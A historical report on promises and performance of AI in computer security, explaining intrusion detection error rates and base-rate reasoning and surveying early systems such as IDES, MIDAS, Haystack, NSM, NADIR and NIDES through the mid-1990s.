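# The Track Record of AI Promises in Computer Security, from Early Intrusion Detection to 2026

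## What an intrusion detector does and how its errors are counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been part of computer security since the 1980s, when researchers proposed programs that would detect intruders by reading a computer's logs. Companies later sold machine-learning detectors for spam, malicious files and network attacks. In the past decade, researchers, companies and governments have also built or predicted systems that search software for flaws and systems that carry out attacks. Intrusion detection is the oldest of these uses, and the terms for counting its errors also apply to the others, because a report of a software flaw, like an intrusion alarm, can be true or false.

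### Audit records and the security officer

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network for activity that looks like an attack or abuse. It works from audit records, each of which logs one event, such as a login, a command or a file access. Some systems read the logs that a machine keeps about itself, while others read network traffic directly. The software compares this data with stored reference data and, when something looks wrong, alerts a person whom the research literature calls the site security officer.

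Axelsson (1998), in *Research in Intrusion-Detection Systems*, compared an intrusion detector to a burglar alarm but noted where the comparison fails. A burglar alarm usually guards an empty building, so any movement is suspicious. An intrusion detector has to watch a computer while people are using it, and must find a few bad events among a great many ordinary ones.

Intrusion detection is automated because computers record too many ordinary events for people to review by hand. Frank (1994), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intrusion Detection*, put the audit data from a single user at 3 to 35 megabytes in an eight-hour day, and noted that an analyst could need hours to review one hour's worth. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) assumes a small site with one security officer, who probably has other duties and can respond to only a few alarms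 a day. It also notes that guards who are used to false alarms respond less carefully to a real one, which security specialists have known since at least 1948.

### Anomaly detection and signature detection

An anomaly detector builds a profile of the normal activity of a user, machine or network over a training period, typically days or weeks, and flags new activity that departs from it. NIST (2007), the US standards agency, gives an example in its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. If web traffic normally takes up 13% of the bandwidth at a network's border during working hours, a much larger share will trigger an alert. The guide is still NIST's current guidance because a revision drafted in 2012 never became final.

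An anomaly detector doesn't need a description of the attack beforehand, so it may catch a new method, or an employee who abuses legitimate access in a way that no written rule covers. Dorothy Denning's influential 1987 model of intrusion detection is based on this idea. However, unusual behaviour can be legitimate. A maintenance job that moves large files once a month may not run during the training period, and will then look like an attack when it does. Attacks can also look normal. An intruder who changes habits slowly can shift the profile until the harmful act no longer stands out, and the system learns to treat any malicious activity during training as normal. According to NIST, analysts also often find it hard to work out why an anomaly detector raised a particular alert, and so whether to believe it.

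Signature detection flags activity that matches a stored description of a known attack. Early papers also call it "misuse" or "policy-based" detection. NIST's example is an e-mail attachment called "freepics.exe", the mark of a known piece of malicious software. The comparison is simple and fast, and it can keep false alarms low. But a signature for that file name will miss the same program renamed "freepics2.exe", and no signature exists for an attack that nobody has yet analysed. Writing signatures takes skill and time, so most sites get them from an outside supplier. A broader signature catches more variants of an attack but also flags more harmless activity that resembles it.

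Because the two strategies have different weaknesses, researchers suggested as early as 1988 that one system should combine them. According to NIST, most products in 2007 used more than one method.

### Four rates and a denominator

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless events that raise one. A tester can measure both in a laboratory by feeding the detector known attacks and known harmless activity.

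The officer needs a different number, the chance that the current alarm is real. This is precision, the share of alarms that are true, which Axelsson calls the "Bayesian detection rate". It also depends on the base rate, the share of examined events that are attacks. Specialists use these terms inconsistently, so it is worth checking what any percentage is a percentage of. Axelsson's article sometimes uses "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, though it formally defines the term differently. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, uses "Bayesian detection rate" for the plain detection rate.

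A false alarm rate also depends on the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one event. Suppose a detector raises 50 false alarms in a day on a network that carries 5 million packets (the small pieces into which networks divide data) in 20,000 sessions. The false alarm rate is 0.001% per packet but 0.25% per session, which is 250 times higher, although the officer faces the same 50 alarms. McHugh argues that the right unit is the data the detector uses to reach one decision. That is the packet for a program that checks each packet on its own, and the session for one that follows a whole exchange between two machines. If the tester imposes a different unit, the rate favours some designs over others. Precision depends less on the choice of unit because it needs only a count of true and false alarms.

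One way around the difficulty is to report false alarms per day. Mell, Hu and colleagues (2003), in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, think this is probably the better choice, since outsiders often cannot tell what unit a commercial product uses internally. McHugh objects that the figure mixes the quality of the detector with the speed of the network, because the same detector on a much busier network might produce ten or a hundred times as many false alarms a day. Both points seem right. A daily count describes the officer's workload at one site, but it is little guide to the workload at another unless the volume of traffic is also reported.

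Detections and false alarms also rise and fall together. Many detectors give each event a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless events. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool engineers developed for radar in the Second World War, plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It runs from the corner where the detector never raises an alarm to the corner where it always does. A detector that guesses at random lies on the diagonal between them, so a useful one must lie above it. Some signature detectors have only one point on the plot, because a pattern either matches or does not. For detectors with several points, Mell and colleagues note that choosing the best one requires knowing the cost of a false alarm, the value of a detection and the proportions of attack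 and normal traffic, none of which the curve shows.

### Bayes' rule and the medical test

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects precision to the other three rates:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

The top line is the share of all events that are attacks and raise an alarm. The bottom line adds the harmless events that raise one too. The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of true cases for each false one:

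odds that an alarm is true = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

Axelsson explains the consequence with a medical test before applying it to intrusions. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and the test is positive for 99% of people who have it and negative for 99% of people who do not. If a patient tests positive, how likely is it that the patient is ill?

In a population of one million, the numbers come out as follows.

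| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Healthy | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 people with a positive result, 99 are ill, about 1%. The odds of illness are 1 to 9,999 before the test, and a positive result multiplies them by 99 (0.99 ÷ 0.01), giving 1 to 101. The result is strong evidence, making the disease about a hundred times more likely, but the disease was so unlikely to begin with that the patient is still almost certainly healthy. Axelsson admits he found this surprising. Leaving the starting odds out of the estimate is a common error called the base-rate fallacy.

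The odds form also shows that lowering the false alarm rate helps much more here than raising the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% only increases the multiplier from 99 to 100. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead increases the multiplier to 990 and precision to about 9%. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because a test that declared everyone healthy would be right 99.99% of the time but detect none of the sick.

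### What counts as AI

The term "AI" has covered different techniques at different times. In the 1980s, applied AI mostly meant expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules obtained from human specialists. By 1994, Frank's survey of AI in intrusion detection covered expert systems, programs that derive their own rules from past data, neural networks, decision trees, clustering and statistical anomaly detection. Among intrusion detectors, Axelsson classed a system as anomaly detection only if it learned from past behaviour automatically. If a person studied the same data and wrote the conclusions into an expert system, he classed it as signature detection.

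Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples, had been in common use for several security tasks for nearly 20 years by 2021, when Musser and Garriott reviewed the field in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* for a Georgetown University research centre. They also found that the term "AI" was common in security marketing, with advertisements that compared products to the immune system. The term has since come to suggest mainly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can read and write code.

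The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count early expert systems, machine learning and language models as AI, but not software that only carries out rules defined entirely by people. By this definition, an expert system that draws conclusions from encoded knowledge is AI and a plain list of attack signatures seems not to be, but the two can be hard to tell apart, so the definition does not settle every case.

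It is harder to say whether simple statistical programs count as AI. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a program that predicts by taking an average is not AI. This might exclude some early profiles of user behaviour that Frank would have included. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, that the Commission excludes some machine-learning systems merely because a basic statistical rule could match their performance.

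Because this report tracks promises, it uses "AI" as people used the term at the time. The term therefore covers expert systems, statistical and learned profiles of normal behaviour, trained classifiers and language models. It excludes plain signature matching, which matters here as the method AI had to outperform.

### How to judge a promise

How much weight a claim deserves depends on who made it, what was measured, who measured it, what data they used, and what happened when the system was used.

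Mell and colleagues at NIST and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported that buyers too often chose intrusion detectors based on vendors' claims and limited reviews in trade magazines. Sales were an estimated $350 million in 2001, yet there was no rigorous and comprehensive method of testing the products. Four years after that report, NIST's guide still warned that performance data from other parties often came without an explanation of how it was produced.

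Net Squared (2007), a company that examined anomaly detectors, observed that researchers usually publish false positive and false negative rates but leave out the base rate, the proportion of events that are attacks. Without it, a reader cannot calculate precision. Similarly, a count of the flaws a tool has "found" is incomplete without the number of wrong reports.

The test data matter because no standard network exists. Mell and colleagues point out that ordinary network-management tools can set off alarms, so the same product may have a different false alarm rate at each site, and that a detection rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester chose. *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, a test by the magazine Network Computing of two products that block network attacks, reported no false positives on a test bed with traffic the reviewers had generated. The reviewers at first saw many on the magazine's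 live network, some caused by an ordinary instant-messaging program, but adjusting the settings reduced the number considerably.

Whether a detector in use counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. Musser and Garriott distinguish a counterfactual standard, based on how defenders would fare today without the technology, from a historical one, based on whether security has improved over time. In some industries the number of events that might signal an attack had grown from several hundred to several million a day, and companies could hardly have coped without automated screening, so it was a real success by the counterfactual standard. By the historical standard, Musser and Garriott call a technology "transformative" only if it lowers the number of threats needing a human response and keeps it down, or substantially changes security practice.

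## The first proposals and prototypes, 1980 to 1989

The idea of using a program to search a computer's logs for intruders comes from a consultant's 1980 report. Over the next decade, US military and intelligence agencies paid for a series of prototypes. The consultant had expected that nearly all the unusual behaviour such a program found would be harmless, and the builders of the prototypes soon ran into this problem.

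### Anderson's report

Anderson (1980), in *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance*, reported on a study for an unnamed customer that wanted better security auditing on its mainframe computers. The customer collected accounting records from every machine each day and kept several years of them on tape. It also produced weekly or monthly security reports from these records, but most went to data-processing staff rather than security officers. Some of those staff could open database files directly, without leaving a trace in the application's log. The records were also poorly suited to security work because they were meant for billing. On some systems they showed how much data had moved but not whether a program had read or written it.

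Anderson classified attackers by the traces they would leave. An external penetrator has no right to use the computer. Repeated failed logins might reveal him, but most large systems did not record them because doing so took too many resources. A masquerader logs in with another person's name and password, so the computer cannot distinguish him from the real owner. A legitimate user may abuse his own access. A clandestine user has gained supervisory control and can evade logging altogether. Anderson called him "the little man who isn't there" and saw almost no chance of finding him in the machine's own records.

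Anderson was most interested in the masquerader, because a masquerader's activity adds to that of the account's owner. The account should show extra use, such as sessions at odd hours, more data than usual, or files that the owner never opens. To detect this, a program needs a measure of what is normal for each user. Anderson expected less success against legitimate users who misused their access, because their activity might look ordinary. No statistical test would catch someone who printed Snoopy calendars or extracted two extra records, but one should catch someone who copied a great deal of data.

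Anderson's system would run once a day. It would summarize the records of each session, group the sessions in which a user opened the same set of files, and compare each new session with the history of its group. It would report a session if its length, volume of data or another measured quantity was more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average, where the standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around that average. It would also report any combination of files that the user had not opened before. Anderson took the 2.58 limit to mark the outer 5% of values, but on a bell-shaped curve only about 1% lie that far out. Usage data may not follow such a curve, so neither percentage can be used to predict how many sessions the system would report.

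He illustrated the difficulty by comparing five users' logins hour by hour on two days about 20 days apart. Adding up the squared differences gave scores of 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107. Depending on the cutoff, the program would probably report the users who scored 41 and 107. Either a masquerader or an irregular working day could explain those scores. A test for odd hours can't work for someone whose normal hours cover the whole week.

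Anderson wrote of the activity in the reports that "nearly all such exceptional use will be benign." He described the system as a filter that would screen out the many users who were doing nothing wrong. An abnormality that did not recur probably meant little, but if it recurred, the security officer could investigate by conventional means. He thought an officer might watch 50 to 100 people at a time, some of them chosen at random, and estimated that the programs would take 42 person-weeks to build.

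### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International in California, presented *An Intrusion-Detection Model* at a conference in 1986 and published it as a journal article in 1987. Axelsson regards it as the paper that really opened the field. Anderson had proposed a daily report, but Denning wanted detection in real time or close to it, with a general model that did not depend on a particular computer, flaw or type of intrusion.

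Denning's model starts with audit records, each of which has six parts: the subject (usually a user), the action, the object of the action (such as a file), any error that resulted, the resources consumed and the time. In her example, a user called Smith tries to copy a game into a system library without permission to write there. The command produces three records, one for running the copy program, one for reading the game file and one for failing to write to the library.

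A profile summarises how a subject normally behaves towards an object. It holds a statistic, such as the number of failed writes in a day, the time between two logins or the processor time a program uses, and specifies which audit records count towards it. When the record of Smith's failed write arrives, the system updates the matching profiles. New users get profiles from templates, because nobody could write one by hand for every combination of user and file.

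The system then applies a statistical test to the updated value. The simplest test compares the value with a fixed limit, such as ten password failures in a short period. Denning also proposed tests with limits calculated from past data, tests on several measures together, and tests on the order or timing of events. If a value fails, the system writes an anomaly record with the event, the time and the profile.

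Rules connect these steps, and each has a condition and an action. A new audit record triggers an update and a test, an anomaly record can trigger a warning to the security officer, and the end of a day triggers new totals and a report. These rules mostly control the system's own processing, unlike the attack descriptions that a human specialist might write for an expert system.

The best-known of the tests uses the mean and the standard deviation of past values. It flags a new value x if

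|x − mean| > d × standard deviation

where d is a number that the operator chooses. The test requires no prior knowledge of what is normal, and it sets different limits for different users. Suppose a user's sessions involve 40 file accesses on average, with a standard deviation of 15. With d = 4, the system flags any session with more than 100. A masquerader who adds 50 accesses to an average session will therefore go unnoticed.

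Denning used Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often the test flags values from the same distribution as the past ones. For any distribution, at most 1/d² of values lie d or more standard deviations from the mean, which is 6.25% for d = 4. On a computer with 1,200 sessions a day, that would mean up to 75 flagged sessions a day from a single measure. If the values followed a bell-shaped curve, the same test would flag about one session every two weeks, so a security officer can't tell from the bound alone how much work to expect.

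False flags also add up when a system tests many measures. Suppose a system tests 25 measures in each session, the number that SRI's 1988 prototype tracked for each user, and each measure independently flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. The chance that a harmless session passes all 25 tests is 0.999 to the 25th power, or about 97.5%. The system would wrongly flag the other 2.5%, about 30 of the 1,200 sessions every day. The total would be lower in practice because real measures overlap. For example, a user who runs an unfamiliar command may set off two or three related measures at once.

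Denning believed that her approach could detect most intrusions, including break-ins, masquerading, viruses and abuse by legitimate users, without information about the flaw an intruder had used. She conceded that someone might escape detection by changing habits gradually, or by using low-level features of the computer that produce too much data to monitor.

Much of this was still a hypothesis, as her own list of open questions shows. She asked whether the approach actually detects intrusions, whether anomalies caused by intrusions can be told apart from other anomalies, how many intrusions would go undetected, and whether the warning would come before serious damage. She left open which measures and tests would discriminate best and whether the system should act on its own. She also asked whether users would see it as a step towards Big Brother. She stated that IDES, the system SRI was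 building on the model, should not replace other security controls.

### Who paid for the prototypes

In *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, Lunt (1988) gave three reasons for the growing interest in intrusion detection: the press was reporting more break-ins, nobody could close every security hole in existing systems, and no technology could stop legitimate users from abusing their authority. She argued that auditing was therefore the last line of defence and that security officers needed automated tools to do it. Lunt led the IDES work at SRI, so her survey also made the case for her own project.

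Almost all the money came from the US government. *Summary of the Trusted Information Systems (TIS) Report on Intrusion Detection Systems* (Marshall, 1991) condenses a survey that a security company prepared for the Air Force. The survey covered nine tools, including the four below.

| System | Main builder | Sponsor | Computer it monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDES | SRI International | US Navy | a DEC-2065 at SRI |
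| MIDAS | National Computer Security Center (NCSC) | the NCSC, part of the National Security Agency | Dockmaster, the NCSC's own message system |
| Haystack | Haystack Laboratories | Air Force Cryptologic Support Center | Unisys mainframes |
| Wisdom and Sense | Los Alamos National Laboratory | the NCSC and the Department of Energy | computers running DEC's VMS operating system |

The Air Force wanted help for security officers on its standard mainframes, especially against insiders, and the NCSC wanted to protect a computer that its own staff used. The Navy paid for a more general system that could in principle be adapted to many machines. Few private companies did similar work, but in 1986 TRW built a tool called Discovery to monitor access to its consumer credit database. According to Proctor's *A Historical Perspective* (2000), TRW used it successfully for several years.

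### IDES and MIDAS

Starting in 1985, the Navy funded SRI to build the Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES). The initial prototype was a proof of concept that tracked three measures for each user and compared each with its historical mean. *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a successor with 36 measures, of which 25 applied to users, six to remote computers and five to the monitored machine as a whole. The user measures included processor time, commands, hours of use, errors and network activity.

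This version addressed several weaknesses of simple profiles. It could keep separate profiles for working days and days off. It also compared each user with a group of similar users, so a clerk whose habits had not changed might still look unusual beside other clerks. It updated the profiles daily and gave older data less weight, so data about 50 days old counted half as much as new data. It combined the measures in a single test that accounted for their correlations, which addressed the overlap problem in the illustration above. It then reported which measures had contributed most. If an intrusion had already affected a profile, the officer could restore an earlier version.

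Lunt and colleagues hypothesized that anyone who exploits a computer's vulnerabilities must use it abnormally, and concluded that a program can detect intrusions by looking for unusual use. The hypothesis is doubtful for insiders, whose records Anderson had expected to look normal. Harmless behaviour can also be unusual, so one cannot tell from this argument how many alarms will be false.

Their claims about particular attackers were more careful. They expected IDES to be "potentially capable" of detecting masqueraders, and they planned expert rules to catch known kinds of intrusion and abuse. That part was not yet fully implemented in October 1988, so the "expert system" was still mainly statistical. They did not claim that IDES would ever be effective against clandestine users, but they thought monitoring might make evasion so difficult that an attacker would prefer to bribe someone.

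IDES ran on two workstations, separate from the computer it watched, so monitoring did not noticeably slow that computer. Axelsson's survey calls IDES one of the best documented systems in the field, but reports no detection or false alarm rate for the 1988 version. SRI continued the work in the 1990s under the name NIDES.

MIDAS, the Multics Intrusion Detection and Alerting System, relied more on written rules. The NCSC developed it with SRI for Dockmaster, a mainframe that NCSC staff and affiliated agencies used mainly for electronic communication. The designers started from how a human security officer might read a log. He might pick out sessions late at night, when the machine is unattended, narrow these to logins from varying locations, and read the few that remain. The designers judged that this work called for knowledge and reasoning under uncertainty, so they built an expert system.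 They also thought that human experts were very bad at finding intruders in logs, so they considered matching them only a minimum requirement.

The rules in MIDAS fell into three groups. The first detected single events that were suspicious in themselves, such as login failures. The second compared a user's behaviour with that user's statistical profile, and the third tracked activity across the whole machine, such as the total number of failed logins. Lower-level rules flagged suspicious activity, and higher-level rules determined whether the flags together justified an alarm. A user who had made 40 command errors, tried certain invalid commands and logged in at an unusual time would trigger the masquerader rule. Axelsson describes MIDAS as the first published system with signature detection.

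The developers tested MIDAS on a subset of Dockmaster's users, replaying recorded data from tape as if it were arriving in real time. It ran faster than they had expected and kept up with the load of the full system, about 1,200 users. It also detected simulated intrusion attempts, at least naive ones. But the developers reported that it raised too many false alarms and that they still needed a way to validate the rules. The test did not establish whether an officer could use the output, but the NCSC still put MIDAS to use on Dockmaster.

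### Haystack

Haystack had a more modest purpose than IDES or MIDAS. Smaha (1988) described a prototype that reduced long audit trails to short summaries of user behaviour, anomalous events and security incidents for an officer to investigate. It did not detect intrusions in real time. The Air Force mainframe wrote its audit records to magnetic tape, which a personal computer then read and analysed.

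Haystack compared each user's behaviour with that user's own past and with a model of acceptable behaviour for the group. It scored sessions by how closely they resembled one of six types of misuse, including break-in attempts, masquerading and the leaking of data. The officer could also look for trends over many sessions, which helped to detect a user who changed habits slowly to train the system to accept the new ones. The group models also guarded against this, because one user cannot easily shift the profile of a whole group.

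The system listed every event directly relevant to security for the officer to read. These were typically less than 0.5% of all audited events, which the developers considered few enough to check by hand. Whether they were few enough depends on the total number of events. Axelsson writes of intrusion detection in general that 0.5% "could well mean 5000 alarms".

His survey gives no results from tests of Haystack against intruders. Haystack's developers listed questions for future research, including how to test an intrusion detection system and measure its effectiveness. They also asked whether such a system could ever be reliable enough to shut down a user without human approval, and how heavy monitoring would affect staff morale.

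### Wisdom and Sense

Wisdom and Sense began at Los Alamos in 1984 as a project to find anomalies in the storage records of nuclear material rather than in computer activity. Marshall's summary names SRI's model as its conceptual basis, but the project started before Denning published that model. In *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity*, Vaccaro (1989) explained why the team did not simply apply standard statistics to computer logs. Most of the data are names and categories rather than quantities, they are very noisy, and usage changes abruptly when people begin new projects or move to another office.

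The "Wisdom" part of the program instead generated its own rules from 10,000 to 100,000 past records. One rule might be that if Bob is working at the main console on a Tuesday, he runs one of three named programs. The program graded a rule higher if it had been more reliable in the past and if it contained more conditions. It discarded rules that were too weak or too similar to others, but a typical set still contained about 100,000. Because the past records might include intrusions, an expert had to estimate in advance what share of the values in each field the program should treat as anomalous, though nobody knew the true share.

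The "Sense" part checked new activity against these rules. For each field of a record, it added up the grades of the violated rules, subtracted the total expected by chance, and divided by the standard deviation of that total. A high result suggested an anomaly. The program also kept a running score for related records, such as those of one user at one terminal, with older records counting less, so several slightly odd sessions could together trigger an alarm.

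This calculation assumed that the rules were independent, but Vaccaro described the rule base as "highly redundant", with many rules reaching the same conclusion in different ways. A single harmless oddity would therefore tend to violate many rules at once, and the score would overstate how unusual it was.

Vaccaro claimed that the approach worked for a wide range of large, repetitive data sets. Wisdom and Sense was fast, making about 20,000 rule checks a second on a $10,000 workstation. In early operational tests it found anomalies of high interest, even in data that people had thought free of them. But by then the team had tried only trivial intrusion scenarios, all of which the program detected. On computers with many users, rules more than a few weeks old tended to produce "unacceptably high anomaly rates". According to Proctor, the results were mixed, and nobody ever used the program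 in production because it was hard to understand how it had built its rules, which made its reports hard to interpret.

### Data, users and tests

The builders had trouble getting suitable data, as Anderson had predicted. Lunt and colleagues wrote that existing logs recorded far too much for useful analysis and still missed much of what mattered, so SRI modified the operating system of its DEC-2065 to produce special audit records. Vaccaro met the same problem on VMS, where the system could hold data for up to nine minutes before writing them to disk, which ruled out a prompt warning. Marshall estimated that 95% of audit data typically had no security significance and added that the challenge was determining which 95% to ignore.

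Proctor, who compared the early systems for the Navy, found that they could generally handle data only from the computers they had been built for, and that they had terrible user interfaces. He blamed the funding, which went to specific research goals rather than to products. Customers were not asking for anything better. Most organisations with money for security spent it on prevention and considered monitoring worthless, and the US government's main evaluation standard, the Orange Book, did not mention intrusion detection.

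At an early intrusion detection workshop hosted by SRI, researchers were arguing about how to reduce false alarms. Proctor suggested that the available data would never support a precise science, and that detectors would work better as aids to human decisions than as measuring instruments. He recalls that a long silence followed. Anderson had similarly presented his 1980 system as a filter to show an officer where to look.

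The survey for the Air Force, completed in September 1990, praised the decade's scientific work but found that researchers had spent too little time on what users needed and on sharing lessons from actual intrusions. Its recommendations for the next five years were a flexible set of tools combining statistical profiles, expert rules and neural networks, and tests with live penetration techniques and data.

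## Systems put to work, 1990 to 1997

The prototypes of the 1980s mostly monitored a single computer, and their builders tested them on recorded data or with a few staged intrusions. After 1990 some detectors ran on busy networks, and SRI sent its software to more than thirty sites. These trials found intrusions that administrators had missed. They produced much less evidence about false alarms, and the clearest figures come from small tests with simulated intruders.

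### Network Security Monitor

Researchers at the University of California, Davis, published the Network Security Monitor (NSM) in 1990. According to Axelsson, it was the first detector to use network traffic as its data source. Earlier systems read the logs of individual computers, and each type of computer kept its logs in its own format. On the local networks of the time, every message passed every machine, so one listening computer could monitor all of them without converting any logs. NSM put no load on the other machines and did not need their administrators' cooperation, but it could not detect attacks that never used the network.

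NSM grouped packets into one-way streams, paired the streams into connections between two machines, and summarised each machine's connections. A simple expert system then judged each connection on four points:

- how unusual it was for these two machines to communicate in this way at this time, and whether the traffic fitted the normal profile of the service (a file transfer of unusual size would not);
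- how much the service allowed a user to do, and how well it checked the user's identity;
- how sensitive the two machines were, by the security officer's own rating, and which of them had started the connection;
- whether the data contained text strings from known attacks.

NSM combined these into a level of suspicion and showed the officer a list of connections sorted by it.

Over two months at UC Davis, NSM monitored more than 111,000 connections and correctly identified more than 300 as intrusions or attempted intrusions. These attacks involved more than 40 computers running six operating systems. The administrators of those computers, who worked without NSM's output, noticed about 1% of the attacks.

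This is good evidence that administrators missed nearly all the attacks on a university network. It is weaker evidence of NSM's accuracy, because Axelsson's account does not give the number of connections NSM flagged wrongly or the number of attacks it missed. The attacks NSM found made up about one connection in 370, or five a day. If NSM had wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless connections, the officer would have had about 18 false alarms a day alongside the five real ones. Because a sorted list has no fixed threshold, the number of false alarms also depends on how far down the officer reads.

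Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and several other Energy Department and Air Force sites also ran NSM. The Davis group's NSM then became part of a larger prototype, DIDS (1992), along with Haystack, the Air Force system of 1988. DIDS tried to follow a person across a network as they changed machines and account names. It correctly classified simulated intrusions in preliminary trials, but Axelsson found no performance figures for it.

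### NADIR at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory built NADIR to protect its own main network, which had nearly 9,000 users and six Cray-class supercomputers. The laboratory divided the network into four partitions by security level. NADIR collected records from three kinds of specialised machine, which checked logins, stored files, and controlled file transfers to a lower security level. It did not read all the traffic or every computer's logs.

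Each week NADIR summarised every user's activity, including the number of attempted logins from each partition, and compared the summary with expert rules. The rules came from interviews with security experts, the laboratory's written security policy and a statistical analysis of past records. Axelsson therefore classes NADIR as a policy-based system rather than an anomaly detector. A security team received printed weekly reports with graphs and could ask for further reports on anything that looked odd.

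NADIR caught intrusions staged by security officers as well as real incidents, including automated logins, attempts to log in with another person's user number, and attempts to reach computers in a partition closed to the user. Most of the real incidents broke rules that the laboratory could state exactly. The developers reported that NADIR had never missed an intrusion attempt that later came to light by other means. This is weak reassurance because it leaves out attempts that nobody noticed, and the developers acknowledged that nobody knew the true number of attempts.

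NADIR's developers also reported quite a high number of false positives, but did not regard this as a major problem because the tool was interactive and the team could review its short list quickly. Several people reading a weekly list can handle a proportion of false alarms that would be unworkable if each one demanded an immediate response. The developers still hoped to detect intrusions within 30 seconds and to add a component that learned users' behaviour.

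Some of NADIR's benefits had little to do with intruders. It exposed errors in the logging and in the monitored machines, and managers learned from it that parts of the network did not operate as they had expected or specified. It also revealed harmless but undesirable behaviour by users, such as severe programming errors, which the staff helped them correct. Users responded very positively, although Denning and Haystack's developers had worried about how people would react to monitoring. Axelsson doubted whether the experience would transfer to other organisations, because the design depended so closely on the Los Alamos network.

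ComputerWatch (1990), a commercial add-on that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for one of its operating systems, relied even more on the officer. It summarised activity, highlighted figures above simple thresholds, and left the officer to decide what to investigate. Its developers found the statistics useful mainly for showing which kinds of activity did not need a closer look.

### From IDES to NIDES

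SRI continued to develop IDES, whose 1988 version had been mainly statistical. By February 1992 one version monitored a network of Sun workstations at SRI and another monitored an IBM mainframe at the FBI. According to Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues (1992) in *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)*, SRI had added expert rules because they were a more efficient way than statistics to catch the use of a known flaw, and because a known attack might not stand out from a user's past behaviour.

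The workstations also changed what a profile could describe. On the older central computers, users logged in, worked and logged out, so the system could measure each session. Workstation users kept several windows open for days or weeks without logging out. SRI's software therefore had to evaluate a continuous stream of activity.

SRI released the rebuilt system in February 1993 as the Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES). *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes how it profiles a "subject", which may be a user, a group, a remote computer or the whole system. NIDES compares the subject's recent behaviour, typically the last few hundred audit records, with a long-term profile. For example, it compares the recent mix of commands with the mix over the past months and expresses the difference as a number called Q.

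Recent behaviour always differs somewhat from the long-term average, because people work on one task at a time. NIDES therefore also keeps a history of the subject's Q values, and converts each new one into a score, S, that shows how unusual it is for that subject. If Q is larger than 80% of its past values, S is 1.28, and if it is larger than 90% of them, S is 1.65. The maximum is 4. NIDES then combines the scores for all n measures:

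T² = (S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₙ²) ÷ n

A high T² means that the subject's recent behaviour is unusual on several measures or very unusual on a few. Unlike the 1988 version, this formula does not explicitly account for correlations between measures. But NIDES sets its alarm threshold from the subject's own past T² values, so correlated measures should not inflate the false alarm rate as they would if the designers had assumed independence.

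Once a day, NIDES added new data to the long-term profile and reduced the weight of old data, as the 1988 version had. Javitz and Valdes recommended halving that weight every 30 days, rather than about every 50. The profile adapted to a user who took on different work, but it would also adapt to an intruder who changed habits slowly, a weakness Denning had conceded in 1987.

The threshold comes from past scores, so the operator in effect chooses the false alarm rate. Javitz and Valdes defined that rate in two ways. One is the share of a normal user's audit records that exceed the threshold. The other is the chance that a normal user sets off an alarm at least once on an average day. Multiplying that chance by the number of users gives a rough idea of how much effort the officer will waste. NIDES used only the per-record definition. If a user generates 1,000 records a day and the threshold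 is set for a 1% rate, about ten records a day will exceed it. Each score reflects recent activity, so consecutive scores are similar, and the ten records may come from one episode or from several.

To keep such repeats from flooding the officer, SRI designed NIDES to notify the officer only when the alert level changed. A component called the resolver removed redundant alarms, since one unusual action could produce hundreds of audit records. The officer could also switch off alerts for a user who was about to do something unusual.

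### The Safeguard study

*Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)* (Anderson, Frivold and Valdes, 1995), SRI's final report on the project, contains one set of detection figures, from a study called Safeguard. (Debra Anderson of SRI is not the Anderson who wrote the 1980 report.) The study used programs rather than people as subjects. It tested whether someone with an exported computer, which they could use only for approved applications, could run a forbidden program disguised as a permitted one.

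*Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component* (Anderson, Lunt and colleagues, 1995) describes a test on about three months of records supplied by Trusted Information Systems, the security company that commissioned the work. Each record summarised one run of a program, including its processor time, memory use and number of files opened. Only 30 of the 288 programs had enough records to profile. SRI trained the profiles on about two months of data and used two further weeks to measure false alarms.

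The researchers ran this test three times and changed the settings after each of the first two rounds. They cut the number of measures from 24 to 12, shortened the recent profile to a single run, and changed how they treated rare values. They also left four programs out of the final detection test because they had set off too many false alarms. One of these programs had clearly changed its behaviour during an earlier test, and the company's staff could not explain why.

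For the detection test, the company identified two resource-intensive programs in the data to stand in for forbidden ones. SRI had only five records of them, four from one program and one from the other. It relabelled each record as if it belonged to each of the 26 remaining programs, giving 130 chances of detection.

| Source of the masquerading records | Chances | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| First program (4 records × 26 profiles) | 104 | 75 (72%) |
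| Second program (1 record × 26 profiles) | 26 | 26 (100%) |
| Total | 130 | 101 (78%) |

When the first program posed as the text editor vi, all four of its records went undetected. Some programs' behavior varies so much that almost any activity looks normal for them.

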